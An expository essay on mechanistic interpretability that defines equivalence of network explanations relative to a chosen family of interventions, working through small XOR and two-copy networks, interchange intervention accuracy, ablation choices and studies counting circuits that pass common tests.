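# Mechanistic Equivalence Relative to the Permitted Interventions

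## Networks as causal models and explanations as claims about interventions

Mechanistic interpretability researchers explain a trained neural network's behaviour by describing its internal computations in simpler terms, such as a short algorithm or a small set of the network's components. They test a description by changing values inside the network and observing the effect on the output. Two explanations are mechanistically equivalent relative to a set of such changes if both correctly predict the effect of every change in the set. Such equivalence is common. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched very small networks exhaustively and nearly always found several conflicting explanations that passed the field's usual tests. Either such a network supports all of these explanations, or the tests were too weak to tell them apart.

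The problem arises even in a network with three internal units. The network receives two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1 (the XOR, or "exclusive or", function). One researcher proposes that an internal unit p detects when both inputs are 1. A colleague proposes that a different unit, q, does this. Each deletes the other's unit, runs the network on all four possible inputs, and gets the right output every time. Both explanations have passed the same test, but the result doesn't show whether the network supports both or the test was too weak to reject either.

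### The network as a causal model

A neural network computes in steps. Each unit takes a weighted sum of values from earlier units and applies a fixed function to it; the resulting number is the unit's activation. The example uses a common function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into 0. Its equations are:

s = ReLU(x + y),  p = ReLU(x + y − 1),  q = ReLU(x + y − 1),  o = s − 2p − 2q

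The network outputs 1 if o is greater than 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

| Input (x, y) | s | p | q | o | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |

These equations form a causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that determines the variable's value from the values of the others. One variable is a direct cause of another if changing the first changes the second while all the other variables are held fixed at some setting. So x is a direct cause of p, and p is a direct cause of o. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) adds a distribution of inputs to the definition, because an explanation is always of some particular behaviour. Here the behaviour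 covers only four inputs.

Researchers developed causal modelling for systems whose equations nobody knows. Geiger and colleagues contrast networks with weather, brains and economies, because a researcher can read and set every variable in a network exactly. The full causal account is therefore available from the start, but for a large model it consists of billions of numbers and is useless to a human reader. It remains an open question which shorter account is faithful to the full one.

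An intervention replaces one or more of the equations with constants. Variables that do not depend on the changed ones keep their values, and downstream variables follow from their usual equations. If the input is (1, 1) and we set p to 0, s is still 2 and q is still 1, so o = 2 − 0 − 2 = 0 and the output remains 0. If we set both p and q to 0, o becomes 2 and the output changes to 1. Setting p to 0 differs from observing that p is 0, because the observation implies that the inputs were not both 1, while setting p gives us no information about the inputs.

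### The values an intervention can impose

The interventions in common use differ mainly in where the imposed value comes from.

Ablation, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes as the simplest kind of intervention, removes a component's contribution. The experimenter still has to choose a value to replace it, and Geiger and colleagues list several conventions: zero, the component's average over a set of inputs, its normal value plus random noise, or its value on some other input (called resampling). This choice can decide the result even when the units themselves are unchanged. In the example, setting p and q to zero leaves o = s, and the network is wrong on one of the four inputs, (1, 1). The average of p over the four inputs is 0.25, as is the average of q. Setting both units to that average gives o = s − 1, and the network is wrong on three of the four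 inputs.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, holds that zero is generally an unprincipled choice unless a unit's default value is 0. p and q meet that condition, since they are 0 on most inputs, but some neurons in a real language model are far from meeting it. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, and tested them on questions about capital cities with two possible answers. Zeroing these neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong answers by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with averages, or with their values from other capital questions, hardly changed the margin. The neurons held nearly the same values on every question, with a typical deviation of 0.12 against a typical size of 2.53. Zeroing them removed a constant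 that the rest of the network relied on, and on these questions there is no sign that it removed any information about which city was correct. Given only the zeroing results, most researchers would take them as good evidence that the 12 neurons help to pick the city.

In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a "source" input, records the value of some unit, and then writes that value into the unit while the network runs on a "base" input. This is the same operation as resampling, but resampling is meant to destroy information, while an interchange inserts specific information so that the researcher can predict what the output should become. An interchange can only give a unit a value that the unit takes on some real input, so in the example it can set p only to 0 or 1, and s only to 0, 1 or 2. The combination of values may still be one that no input produces. With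 base (1, 0) and source (1, 1), an interchange on s produces such a combination, s = 2 with p = q = 0.

Finally, a researcher can set s to any number. Setting it to 10 on the input (1, 1) gives o = 6 and an output of 1. No interchange on s could do this, because s never exceeds 2, so o would be at most −2. Activation steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's internal activations to change its behavior, is similarly unrestricted. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can move activations away from anything the input data would produce, and can even act on a part of the network that has the same value for every input, where an interchange would never have any effect. They conclude that steering may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

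### What an explanation consists of

Méloux and colleagues divide a mechanistic explanation into a "what" and a "where". The "what" is an algorithm, which is itself a small causal model. A natural candidate for the example network has two intermediate variables, EITHER (at least one input is 1) and BOTH (both inputs are 1), and outputs 1 when EITHER is true and BOTH is false.

The "where" is an alignment map, which ties the algorithm's variables to parts of the network. In the definition that Geiger and colleagues give, each variable of the algorithm gets its own group of network variables, the groups do not overlap, and whatever is left over goes into a group that the explanation ignores. For each group there is also a function from activations to values of the algorithm's variable. Here s corresponds to EITHER, with 0 meaning false and both 1 and 2 meaning true. For BOTH there are three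 candidates:

- the p-explanation places BOTH at p and ignores q;
- the q-explanation places BOTH at q and ignores p;
- the joint explanation places BOTH at p and q together, where (0, 0) means false and (1, 1) means true.

The alignment map need not be defined on every possible activation. For interchange experiments, researchers define it only on activations that some input produces. A setting such as p = 0.25 or s = 10 then corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so the explanation yields no prediction about it. The choice of alignment map therefore also determines which interventions can provide evidence for or against the explanation.

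Many researchers start from the "where" by looking for a circuit, a subset of the network's components said to produce the behaviour, and interpret its parts afterwards. Méloux and colleagues measure a circuit's error as the share of inputs on which the circuit, running alone, disagrees with the full network, which is the test from the opening of this section. The circuit made of s and p and the circuit made of s and q both have zero error. By Méloux and colleagues' definition, the p-explanation and the q-explanation conflict because they put the same algorithm in different places.

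On the interventionist view, associated above all with the philosopher James Woodward, a causal claim is about what would happen under interventions. X causes Y if setting X to a different value would, in suitable circumstances, change Y. The statement "p carries BOTH" therefore means that if someone sets p to 1, the output will be whatever the algorithm gives with BOTH true, and that if someone sets p to 0, the output will be whatever it gives with BOTH false. This means more than that p is 1 exactly when both inputs are 1, which is equally true of q. On this view, an explanation is a long list of conditional predictions, and a test checks some of them.

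A test that checks few of the interventions an explanation makes claims about can be hard to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish causal relevance from causal role. If ablating a component damages the output, the component is relevant, but the same damage may fit several accounts of what it does. Behaviour alone is even weaker evidence. In an example from Laird (2024), *Distributed Alignment Search*, four different causal models all correctly decide whether a number lies between two bounds. One checks the lower bound first and another checks both bounds separately, and only evidence from inside the network could favour one over the other.

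### Computing interchange intervention accuracy by hand

Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, scores an explanation by the share of its predictions that come true. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input c,

IIA = (number of pairs for which the network's output on b, with the aligned units set to their values on c, equals the algorithm's output on b, with the aligned variable set to its value on c) / n

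*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the procedure with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first adds the first two numbers and stores their sum at some location. The base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, replacing the base's stored sum with the source's gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the hypothesis is right, copying the activations at that location from the source run into the base run must make the network output 12, and the network's output must match the algorithm's in the same way for every other pair of inputs.

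For the XOR network, four pairs are enough to show how the p-explanation and the joint explanation differ. They share an algorithm, and therefore its predictions, but differ in which units receive the source values.

| Base | Source | Algorithm predicts | Network, p replaced | Network, p and q replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | o = 1 − 2 = −1, output 0 | o = 1 − 4 = −3, output 0 |
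| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | o = 0 − 2 = −2, output 0 | o = 0 − 4 = −4, output 0 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | o = 2 − 2 = 0, output 0 | o = 2 − 0 = 2, output 1 |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | o = 2 − 2 = 0, output 0 | o = 2 − 0 = 2, output 1 |

The p-explanation is right on two of the four pairs, an IIA of 50%, and the joint explanation is right on all four. Over all sixteen pairs, the joint explanation still scores 100%, and the p-explanation rises to 13 out of 16, or 81%. That increase is not evidence for the p-explanation, because most of the added pairs leave p unchanged and no explanation could fail them. An IIA score depends on how the researcher samples the pairs. The q-explanation gets the same scores as the p-explanation because the two units are interchangeable in the equations.

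In this case the test was at fault. Deleting q and checking the output shows that p is sufficient for the behaviour. But the p-explanation also implies that the output follows p while q is still running, which this test does not check, and the failures occur exactly where q overrides p. The researchers could have found this without an interchange. Zeroing p in the intact network on the input (1, 1) gives the same result as the last row of the table, because p is 0 on (0, 0). The difference between the tests came from which unit the researchers changed and what they left in place.

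### Redundancy and multiple explanations

In the example network, p and q each suffice for the correct output on (1, 1). Philosophers call an event with several independently sufficient causes overdetermined. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes overdetermination as ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks, and as a difficulty for every application of an interventionist theory. Here, zeroing either p or q alone leaves the output unchanged on every input, so a researcher who ablates one unit at a time will conclude that neither matters. Mueller argues that interpretability methods systematically miss causes for this reason.

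Ablating components together can reveal redundancy that ablating them one at a time misses. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice. Activity on both sides of a motor area in the mouse brain predicts a coming movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity pattern recovered quickly, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. The two sides were partly redundant, and either could restore the other. Similarly, when researchers ablate a language model's attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

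Redundancy differs from having several explanations that pass, and a network can have either without the other. Redundancy is a property of the network alone, but the number of explanations that pass also depends on the tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the existence of several passing explanations non-identifiability, and treats it as a property of the system together with the questions asked of it, the explanations admitted and the measure of error, of which IIA is one. The paper counts overdetermination as one source of non-identifiability, which is fair, since two sufficient pathways can lead to two explanations.

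The XOR network is redundant, but its three candidate explanations do not all tie under interchange interventions. The p-explanation and the q-explanation fail, and the joint explanation, which describes the redundancy correctly, passes.

Deleting q permanently gives the reverse case, with o = s − 2p. The network then has no redundancy, since without s the output is always 0, and without p the output is wrong on (1, 1). Yet s can still be read in two ways. It may stand for EITHER, with 1 and 2 both meaning true. Or it may stand for "exactly one input is 1", with only the value 1 meaning true, in an algorithm that outputs 1 when this variable is true and BOTH is false. The second reading is odd, because BOTH then never affects the output on ordinary inputs, but it agrees with every activation and output in all four ordinary runs. An interchange can distinguish the two readings. If s = 2 is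 copied from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the network outputs 1, as the EITHER reading predicts, whereas the other reading predicts 0. A researcher who cannot perform that intervention, or has not thought of it, cannot rule out either explanation, even though the network has no redundant parts.

In real models it can be difficult to tell which of the two is present. In a second experiment, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as a riddle about *The Lion King* whose intermediate answer is Simba and whose final answer is Scar. Copying the activations of 12 selected neurons from a run on the first step usually switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer. Where this worked, non-overlapping subsets of the 12 often each produced the switch: in 3 of 10 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B, judged by the model's scores rather than by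 the text it wrote. Several claims of the form "these neurons control the answer" therefore pass the same test. This is limited evidence of redundancy, because each subset suffices to change the output, whereas in the XOR network p and q each suffice to preserve it when the other fails. The alternatives were also much more common where the model's original preference was slight (13 of 15 questions, against 4 of 13 where it was strong), a pattern that Yavuz presents as exploratory. If a model is nearly undecided, a small change almost anywhere may be enough to switch its preference, and many sets of neurons would then pass the test without duplicating one another's function.

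## Equivalence defined relative to a family of interventions

Yavuz's experiments left open whether several sets of neurons passed because the models have redundant parts or because the test was easy. Deciding between these explanations requires a definition of equivalence that specifies the tests. Causal modellers already had such definitions. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) calls two causal models interventionally equivalent with respect to a chosen set of variables if fixing any subset of those variables, at any values, gives the same distribution over the set in both models. In an example from *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020), two models agree under every intervention on a variable Z₃ but differ under interventions on Z₁ or Z₂. Whether those two models are equivalent therefore depends on which variables a researcher may set.

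### Queries, admissible explanations and error

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* brings this idea to neural networks. To specify an interpretability task, a researcher chooses three things:

- a distribution μ over causal queries, where a query is any well-defined question about the network, such as which outputs it produces when unit p has the value 1;
- a class E of admissible explanations, such as all circuits, or all alignments of one algorithm with the network;
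- an error measure D, which compares the network's answer to a query with the explanation's answer.

The loss of an explanation e is its average error over the queries:

L(e) = sum over all queries q of μ(q) × D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)

The paper calls a task identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest loss, ignoring differences the researcher has declared unimportant in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinates. Familiar scores correspond to special cases of the loss L. For example, if every interchange intervention has the same weight, and the error is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one, then IIA equals 1 − L.

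Two explanations are equivalent relative to a family of queries I if both have zero error on every query in I. Explanations that meet this condition are the exact survivors of I, and Z(I) is the set of them. A tie occurs when Z(I) has two or more members. For a finite family, the weights in μ do not affect Z(I) if none is zero, because the weighted average of the errors is then zero only when every error is zero. The weights matter once a researcher tolerates some error.

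### What happens when the family or the class grows

If a family J contains every query in I and some others, any explanation with zero error on J also has zero error on I. Z(J) is therefore a subset of Z(I), so adding queries can remove explanations from the zero-error set but never add any. If we instead keep the queries fixed and admit more candidate explanations, the errors of the old candidates do not change, so every explanation already in the set remains and new ones may join it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concludes from the first result that using fewer queries cannot make an explanation unique.

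Equivalence covers every query in the family, but a researcher usually runs only a sample of them. An explanation that fails on 1% of queries has a 37% chance of passing 100 random ones (0.99 to the power 100). Sampling more queries from the same family makes such failures easier to detect, but it can't distinguish explanations that agree on every query in the family. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pictures of three coloured handwritten digits, in which the hue of the ink is correlated with the size of the digit. Networks trained on 60,000 such pictures made no errors on new pictures of the same kind. When the experimenters edited single digits, the networks disagreed with labels based on shape on 26% of the edits, the same rate at which labels based on hue disagree with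 those based on shape. Testing on more pictures with the usual link between hue and digit would never have revealed this.

### Two copies of one input

An appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* works through a network smaller than the XOR network. The input X is 0 or 1, here with equal probability. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if A or B is 1, so Y always equals X, and either copy is enough to produce it.

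The admissible explanations are the four circuits that can be formed from the two units: {A}, {B}, {A, B} and the empty circuit. To compute a circuit's output on a query, we set every unit outside the circuit to 0 and perform the intervention on what is left, so intervening on a unit outside the circuit has no effect on its output. The error on a query is the fraction of the two inputs on which the circuit's output differs from the network's.

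The first query involves no intervention and asks only for the output. In the circuit {A}, B is 0 and Y equals A, which equals X, so the error is 0. By symmetry, {B} also has an error of 0, as does {A, B}, which is the whole network. The empty circuit always outputs 0 and has an error of 0.5, so the other three circuits tie as explanations. A preference for small circuits rules out {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied, and the paper proves that no preference that treats the two units alike can break this tie.

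The tie depends on the value substituted for a missing unit. If that value is 1 instead of 0, the circuits {A} and {B} output 1 on every input and have an error of 0.5, so only {A, B} remains, without any further query.

Suppose we keep the value 0, add the four single-unit interventions, and weight all five queries equally. Each cell below gives the circuit's output, with its error in brackets.

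| Query | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | X (0) | X (0) | X (0) |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0 (0.5) | X (0) | X (0) |
| Set A to 1 | 1 | 1 (0) | X (0.5) | 1 (0) |
| Set B to 0 | X | X (0) | 0 (0.5) | X (0) |
| Set B to 1 | 1 | X (0.5) | 1 (0) | 1 (0) |
| Loss | | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

Both small circuits fail under the four added interventions. Only the larger circuit remains exact, and it represents the redundancy, much as the joint explanation did for the XOR network. The added interventions are interchanges because each sets a unit to a value that it takes on one of the two inputs.

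The two results about growing families hold for exact survivors but not for best scorers. In the example, suppose a researcher admits only {A} and {B} and asks two queries, "no intervention" and "set B to 0". Then {A} is the only survivor. Adding the query "set B to 1" leaves no survivor, and the two circuits tie for the lowest loss, 1/6, so the extra query has increased the number of best explanations from one to two. Admitting {A, B}, whose loss is 0, then reduces that number to one. A researcher who always reports the top-scoring explanation without checking whether its error is zero can't rely on either result.

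### How one added query can pick the winner

The paper adds all four interventions at once. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, adds them one at a time. A researcher starts from the output query, keeps only exact survivors, and prefers the smallest.

If the researcher adds "set B to 0", the network still outputs X. The circuits {A} and {A, B} predict this correctly and {B} does not, so the smallest remaining circuit is {A}. If the researcher adds "set B to 1" instead, {A} is wrong and {B} is right, so the smallest remaining circuit is {B}. Likewise, adding "set A to 0" leaves {B} as the smallest, and adding "set A to 1" leaves {A}.

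The two units are interchangeable in the network, so the choice of value, 0 or 1, decided the result. Each of these researchers could truthfully report a unique smallest circuit that passed an intervention the other circuit failed. Breaking a tie is evidence against the explanation that fails, but it shows very little about the remaining explanation until that one is tested with the corresponding interventions on its own units.

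Researchers searching for circuits in language models face a version of this choice. They can replace a component's value in a run on a normal prompt with its value from a corrupted prompt (noising), or replace its value in the corrupted run with the normal one (denoising). *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) compares the two on a component that computes A OR B. Noising A or B alone leaves the output unchanged, since the other still supplies the right value, while denoising either one restores the output. If the normal input is 1 and the corrupted input is 0, noising A in the network above sets it to 0, and denoising A sets it to 1.

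Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalise the point. They prove that noising cannot recover every input to an OR and that denoising cannot recover every input to an AND. They also prove that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output needs only one input to each OR, and that it can be any of them. Most circuit-discovery methods rely on noising and favour small circuits, and Chen and colleagues give the resulting incompleteness as a reason circuits differ between runs. To fix this, they use both kinds of intervention. In the two-copy network, this means setting each unit both to 0 and to 1, which leaves only {A, B}.

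### Average error and worst-case error

Hardly any explanation of a real network has zero error, so researchers accept explanations whose score is good enough. If the score is an average, the result about adding queries no longer holds. With a tolerance of 0.15, {A} fails on the five queries in the table because its loss is 0.2. If we add five interventions on units that have no connection to the output, {A} correctly predicts that they change nothing, so its total error stays the same and its loss falls to 0.1. {A} now passes, although it still fails on every query it failed before. The p-explanation of the XOR network benefited from easy pairs in the same way.

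A worst-case criterion prevents this. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, measure the distance between two causal models by the largest difference in their predictions over all allowed interventions and all inputs, and count one model as an approximation of the other if that distance is at most α. Adding an intervention can raise a maximum or leave it alone, but can't lower it, so an explanation that fails under one family fails under every larger one. The largest entry for {A} in the table is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 after someone adds five easy queries, or five thousand. (If one also takes the worst input instead of averaging over inputs, it is 1.)

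Beckers and colleagues also explain why one might prefer an average. A person who sets a room to 70°F does not mean a room with one very hot corner and ice everywhere else, although its average temperature could be exactly right. If the worst case includes that arrangement, a useful account of how thermostats affect rooms will fail. They propose weighting the detailed ways of carrying out an intervention by how likely each is, averaging over them, and taking the worst case only over the interventions that the simpler model describes. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, report that earlier methods for learning abstractions mostly average over interventions, and that one takes the maximum. Their own method averages over interventions and takes the worst case over the distributions of outside inputs.

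Nobody can run every intervention on a large network, and the largest error in a sample may be well below the true maximum. The average error is easier to estimate, but a reader needs to know which queries went into it.

With any tolerance, agreement also stops sorting explanations into classes, whichever way one combines the errors. If e₁ always agrees exactly with e₂, and e₂ with e₃, then e₁ agrees exactly with e₃. But if e₁ and e₂ agree only to within 0.1, and so do e₂ and e₃, then e₁ and e₃ may be 0.2 apart. "Approximately equivalent" therefore describes a pair of explanations, and it can mislead when applied to a whole group.

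### Weak tests and degeneracy relative to a reference family

We can use these definitions to distinguish degeneracy from weak testing. Let I be the permitted family under which some explanations tie, and let J be a reference family that contains I.

- The tie is due to weak tests, relative to J, if J contains a separating intervention, on which one of the explanations agrees with the network and another does not.
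- The tie is degeneracy, relative to J, if all the tied explanations keep zero error throughout J.

The tied explanations may also all fail on the same members of J. Testing on J then rules them all out, leaving no tie to classify.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, illustrate how equivalence depends on the available interactions with an example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at the filings, weighing them and lifting them reveal no difference, but a magnet does. The filings are equivalent relative to the first three tests, but those tests are weak if the reference family includes the magnet. Joshi and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state the class of interventions with each claim, along with the class of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish.

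The same tie can be due to weak tests or to degeneracy, depending on the reference family. Let I contain only the output query on the two-copy network, under which {A}, {B} and {A, B} tie. Relative to the five queries in the table, the tie is due to weak tests. A second reference family contains the output query and the interventions that give A and B the same value. Relative to this family, the tie is degeneracy, because the network and all three circuits output 0 when both units are 0 and output 1 when both are 1. This restriction is realistic, since a researcher who can only replace a whole layer's activations with those from another input can perform no other interventions on these two units.

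A finding of weak tests still holds when the reference family J is enlarged, because the larger family still contains the separating intervention. A finding of degeneracy relative to J may not hold, since the enlargement may add an intervention that separates. A claim of degeneracy is therefore only as strong as the reference family it uses, and it has no definite meaning unless that family is named.

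Khanzadeh and colleagues arrange reference families by cost. In the simplest case, the cost of an intervention is the number of variables it changes from their observed values. The separation cost of two causal models is the lowest cost of any intervention for which they give different results. The models are equivalent within radius r if no intervention of cost r or less separates them. As r grows, classes of equivalent models can split but never merge.

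The two-copy network shows why the radius matters. Suppose the input X is 1, so both copies, A and B, are 1, and a researcher can set only A and B. One explanation is that the output is A OR B. Another is that the output comes straight from X and the copies do nothing. Under both explanations, the output stays at 1 if the researcher sets just one copy to 0. If the researcher sets both to 0, the output is 0 under the first explanation and 1 under the second. The tie on single-copy tests is therefore degeneracy if only one copy may be set at a time (radius 1), but a result of weak testing if both may be set together (radius 2). For this reason, Beckers and colleagues insist on interventions on several variables and criticise an earlier measure of distance between causal models that considers only one variable at a time.

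A reference family must also specify what the researcher measures after each intervention. Two explanations can predict the same output but different values for an intermediate unit, in which case measuring the output alone won't distinguish them, but measuring the unit will. *Partially Observed Structural Causal Models* (2026) therefore defines equivalence relative to both a family of interventions and a fixed observation process, which researchers may not change afterwards to rescue a claim that two models are equivalent.

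### Matching the network and agreeing with each other

If two explanations both match the network on every query in a family, they also agree with each other on those queries. Two explanations can also agree without matching the network, if they make the same mistakes.

The difference matters in practice for the procedure of Khanzadeh and colleagues. They start with a set of candidate explanations, run an intervention on which the candidates disagree, discard those that the result contradicts, and repeat until no permitted intervention within the chosen radius separates the remaining ones. The stopping condition depends only on the candidates, so a researcher can check it without knowing how the network works. If the initial set included a correct explanation, every remaining candidate matches the network on every permitted intervention within the radius, including those that nobody ran.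 If it did not, the remaining candidates may agree and all be wrong. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested this with networks that bypass a unit on which every candidate relied. Guarantees about interventions on that unit could then be void without any sign of trouble. Twenty further random interventions refuted 69% of these guarantees, a good rate for so little work, but left the rest unrefuted.

A second complication is that an explanation may make no prediction about some interventions, such as setting p to 0.25 in the XOR network. Beckers and colleagues use the map between a detailed model and a simpler one to derive which interventions on the two models correspond, and some interventions on the detailed model have no counterpart. Suppose someone explains the two-copy network with a single variable N, the number of copies that are 1, and says that the output is 1 when N is more than 0. Setting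 both copies to 1 corresponds to setting N to 2. Setting only A to 1 has no counterpart, because it makes N equal to 1 on one input and 2 on the other. On their definition, however, setting a unit that an explanation leaves out corresponds to doing nothing, so {A} does make a prediction about "set B to 1", and the prediction is wrong.

The N-explanation makes a prediction for only one of the five queries in the table, and that prediction is correct. It never contradicts {A} or {A, B}, but {A} and {A, B} contradict each other when someone sets B to 1. "Never disagreeing where both make predictions" is therefore not an equivalence relation, because it is not transitive. This criterion also favors vague explanations, because an explanation that predicts almost nothing will meet it when compared with nearly any other.

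The definition given earlier avoids this by comparing each explanation with the network, provided that a missing prediction doesn't count as a success. The N-explanation and {A, B} tie only if we remove the four interventions on single units from the family. Removing them may be reasonable, and the two explanations do tie under interventions on both copies together, but anyone reporting the tie should say that it holds relative to the smaller family.

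### Equivalence through implementations

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, instead call two interpretations equivalent if they have the same set of implementations. An interpretation is a simpler causal model of a network. Its implementations are all the versions of the network, with the same variables but possibly different weights, for which the interpretation is an acceptable abstraction under some map in a given map class.

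To allow for degrees of equivalence, Sun and Toneva measure the distance between the two sets. They find the distance from each implementation in either set to the nearest one in the other, and take the largest of these distances as the distance between the interpretations.

Equivalence requires two explanations to have the same set of implementations, which is a much stronger condition than a tie on one network. A tie shows only that the sets overlap, since that network belongs to both, and this is how Sun and Toneva interpret the conflicting explanations found by Méloux and colleagues. The circuits {A} and {B}, for example, tie on the output query in the original network. In a different network, where B still copies X but the output depends only on A, {A} passes that query and {B} fails. The two explanations are therefore not equivalent, and showing this requires no intervention on the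 original network. The verdict depends on the map class, however. If the maps may place the copy of X at either unit, {A} and {B} become one interpretation with two possible locations, and their sets of implementations are identical.

The definition still depends on the permitted interventions, even though it compares sets of networks. Sun and Toneva prove that if one may choose the level of abstraction freely, any two networks with the same outputs count as equivalent. Their proof reduces each network to a single step from input to output, where only interventions on the input and the output have counterparts. This removes every internal intervention from the family and leaves only the output query. A more flexible map class can have a similar effect.

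The method Sun and Toneva use in practice also involves interventions. They score two models by checking whether the internal representations of one model's implementations resemble each other more than they resemble those of the other model's implementations. This score, called congruity, is near 1 when the two groups are indistinguishable and near 0 when they are clearly different. They tested it on deciding whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, using six hand-written algorithms and 100 networks for each. Networks that shared an algorithm scored high. Different algorithms that all sort the list first averaged 0.43 with one another, while sorting algorithms averaged 0.01 with counting algorithms. On a task in which language models must work out which of two people in a sentence receives something, models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families averaged 0.73 and 0.92 respectively,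 compared with 0.13 between the families. The permutation result is the stronger evidence because the experimenters knew the algorithms in advance. For the language models, the standard of comparison came from earlier circuit studies, which relied on interventions of the usual kind.

To obtain implementations of a language model's unknown interpretation, Sun and Toneva replace the outputs of attention heads that seem not to matter for the task, and treat each altered model as another implementation. They acknowledge that the level at which the method compares interpretations depends wholly on these interventions. They describe choosing components by looking for individual ones whose removal leaves the behaviour unchanged. If removing a component means setting its value to 0, both A and B in the two-copy network qualify, but removing both makes the model always output 0.

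## How many explanations pass the usual tests

The two-copy network has only four candidate circuits, so we can check them all by hand. Méloux and colleagues used a program to check the candidate explanations for networks trained to compute logic gates such as AND and XOR. These networks are small enough for the program to check each candidate, with two inputs, two hidden layers of a few units each, and one output per gate.

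The program searches in two ways. The first, a circuit-first search, deletes every unit and connection outside a candidate circuit, runs what is left on the task's inputs, and counts the circuit as perfect if its error is zero. It then interprets each perfect circuit layer by layer, listing the logic gates that fit each unit's recorded activations. If two gates fit the same unit, the circuit has at least two interpretations.

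An algorithm-first search starts from a logical formula, such as "at least one input is 1, and not both", and looks for ways to map each intermediate step to a group of units. A mapping is perfect if its IIA is 100% for every step. A perfect mapping is also minimal if no more inclusive perfect mapping exists.

For one XOR network with two hidden layers of three units, the circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations. The algorithm-first search tried only two formulas and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, some for each.

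Méloux and colleagues then trained many networks of different widths. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians leave out networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The counts of circuit interpretations are lower bounds because, to keep the search feasible, they searched only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network's components.

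In networks with three units per hidden layer, both counts fell as the number of gates a network had to compute at once rose from one to four, and did not change significantly beyond four. Networks can have multiple explanations without training. Some networks with random weights happen to compute a gate, and these also had several explanations.

The largest example is a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. Méloux and colleagues separated out its last layers, which have 3, 3, 3 and 1 units, and found 3,209 circuits that reproduce the behavior of those layers on activations from real images. Joining any of these circuits to all the earlier layers gives a circuit for the full network, so the full network also has at least 3,209. But these circuits differ only in the last few layers, and the searched part is no bigger than the logic-gate networks. The experiment shows that multiple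 circuits still fit equally well with more realistic inputs, but it is weaker evidence about large networks.

### What each count permitted

The counts come from three different tests.

| Count | Changes to the network | What has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect circuits | Delete everything outside the circuit | The output on the task's inputs |
| Interpretations of a circuit | None beyond that deletion | The unit's activations on the task's inputs |
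| Perfect mappings | Interchange one variable of the algorithm at a time, for every pair of inputs | The output |

For circuits, the permitted family contains only the output query. Deleting the other units determines what the circuit predicts, but the test never checks whether the circuit predicts the effect of setting a unit in the intact network. The circuits {A} and {B} of the two-copy network tied on this query, and both failed once we added interventions on single units. The count also includes near-duplicates, because a circuit can keep or drop any connection that makes no difference on the task's inputs. Ten such connections turn one perfect circuit into 1,024.

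The interpretations have passed an even weaker test, because nobody intervened on the units being interpreted. In the XOR network without q, two readings of the unit s fitted every ordinary run, but a single interchange ruled one out. Some of the interpretations, which average 535.8 per circuit, may fail just as easily.

The mappings have passed a causal test, and there are far fewer of them than circuit interpretations. An appendix describes another XOR network of the same size, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. Only four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, with twelve minimal mappings in total. The two searches consider different candidates, so the interventions may not explain the whole difference. The twelve mappings also include some repetition, because two of the formulas, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", are logically equivalent,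 and their mappings use the same units with the labels "true" and "false" exchanged.

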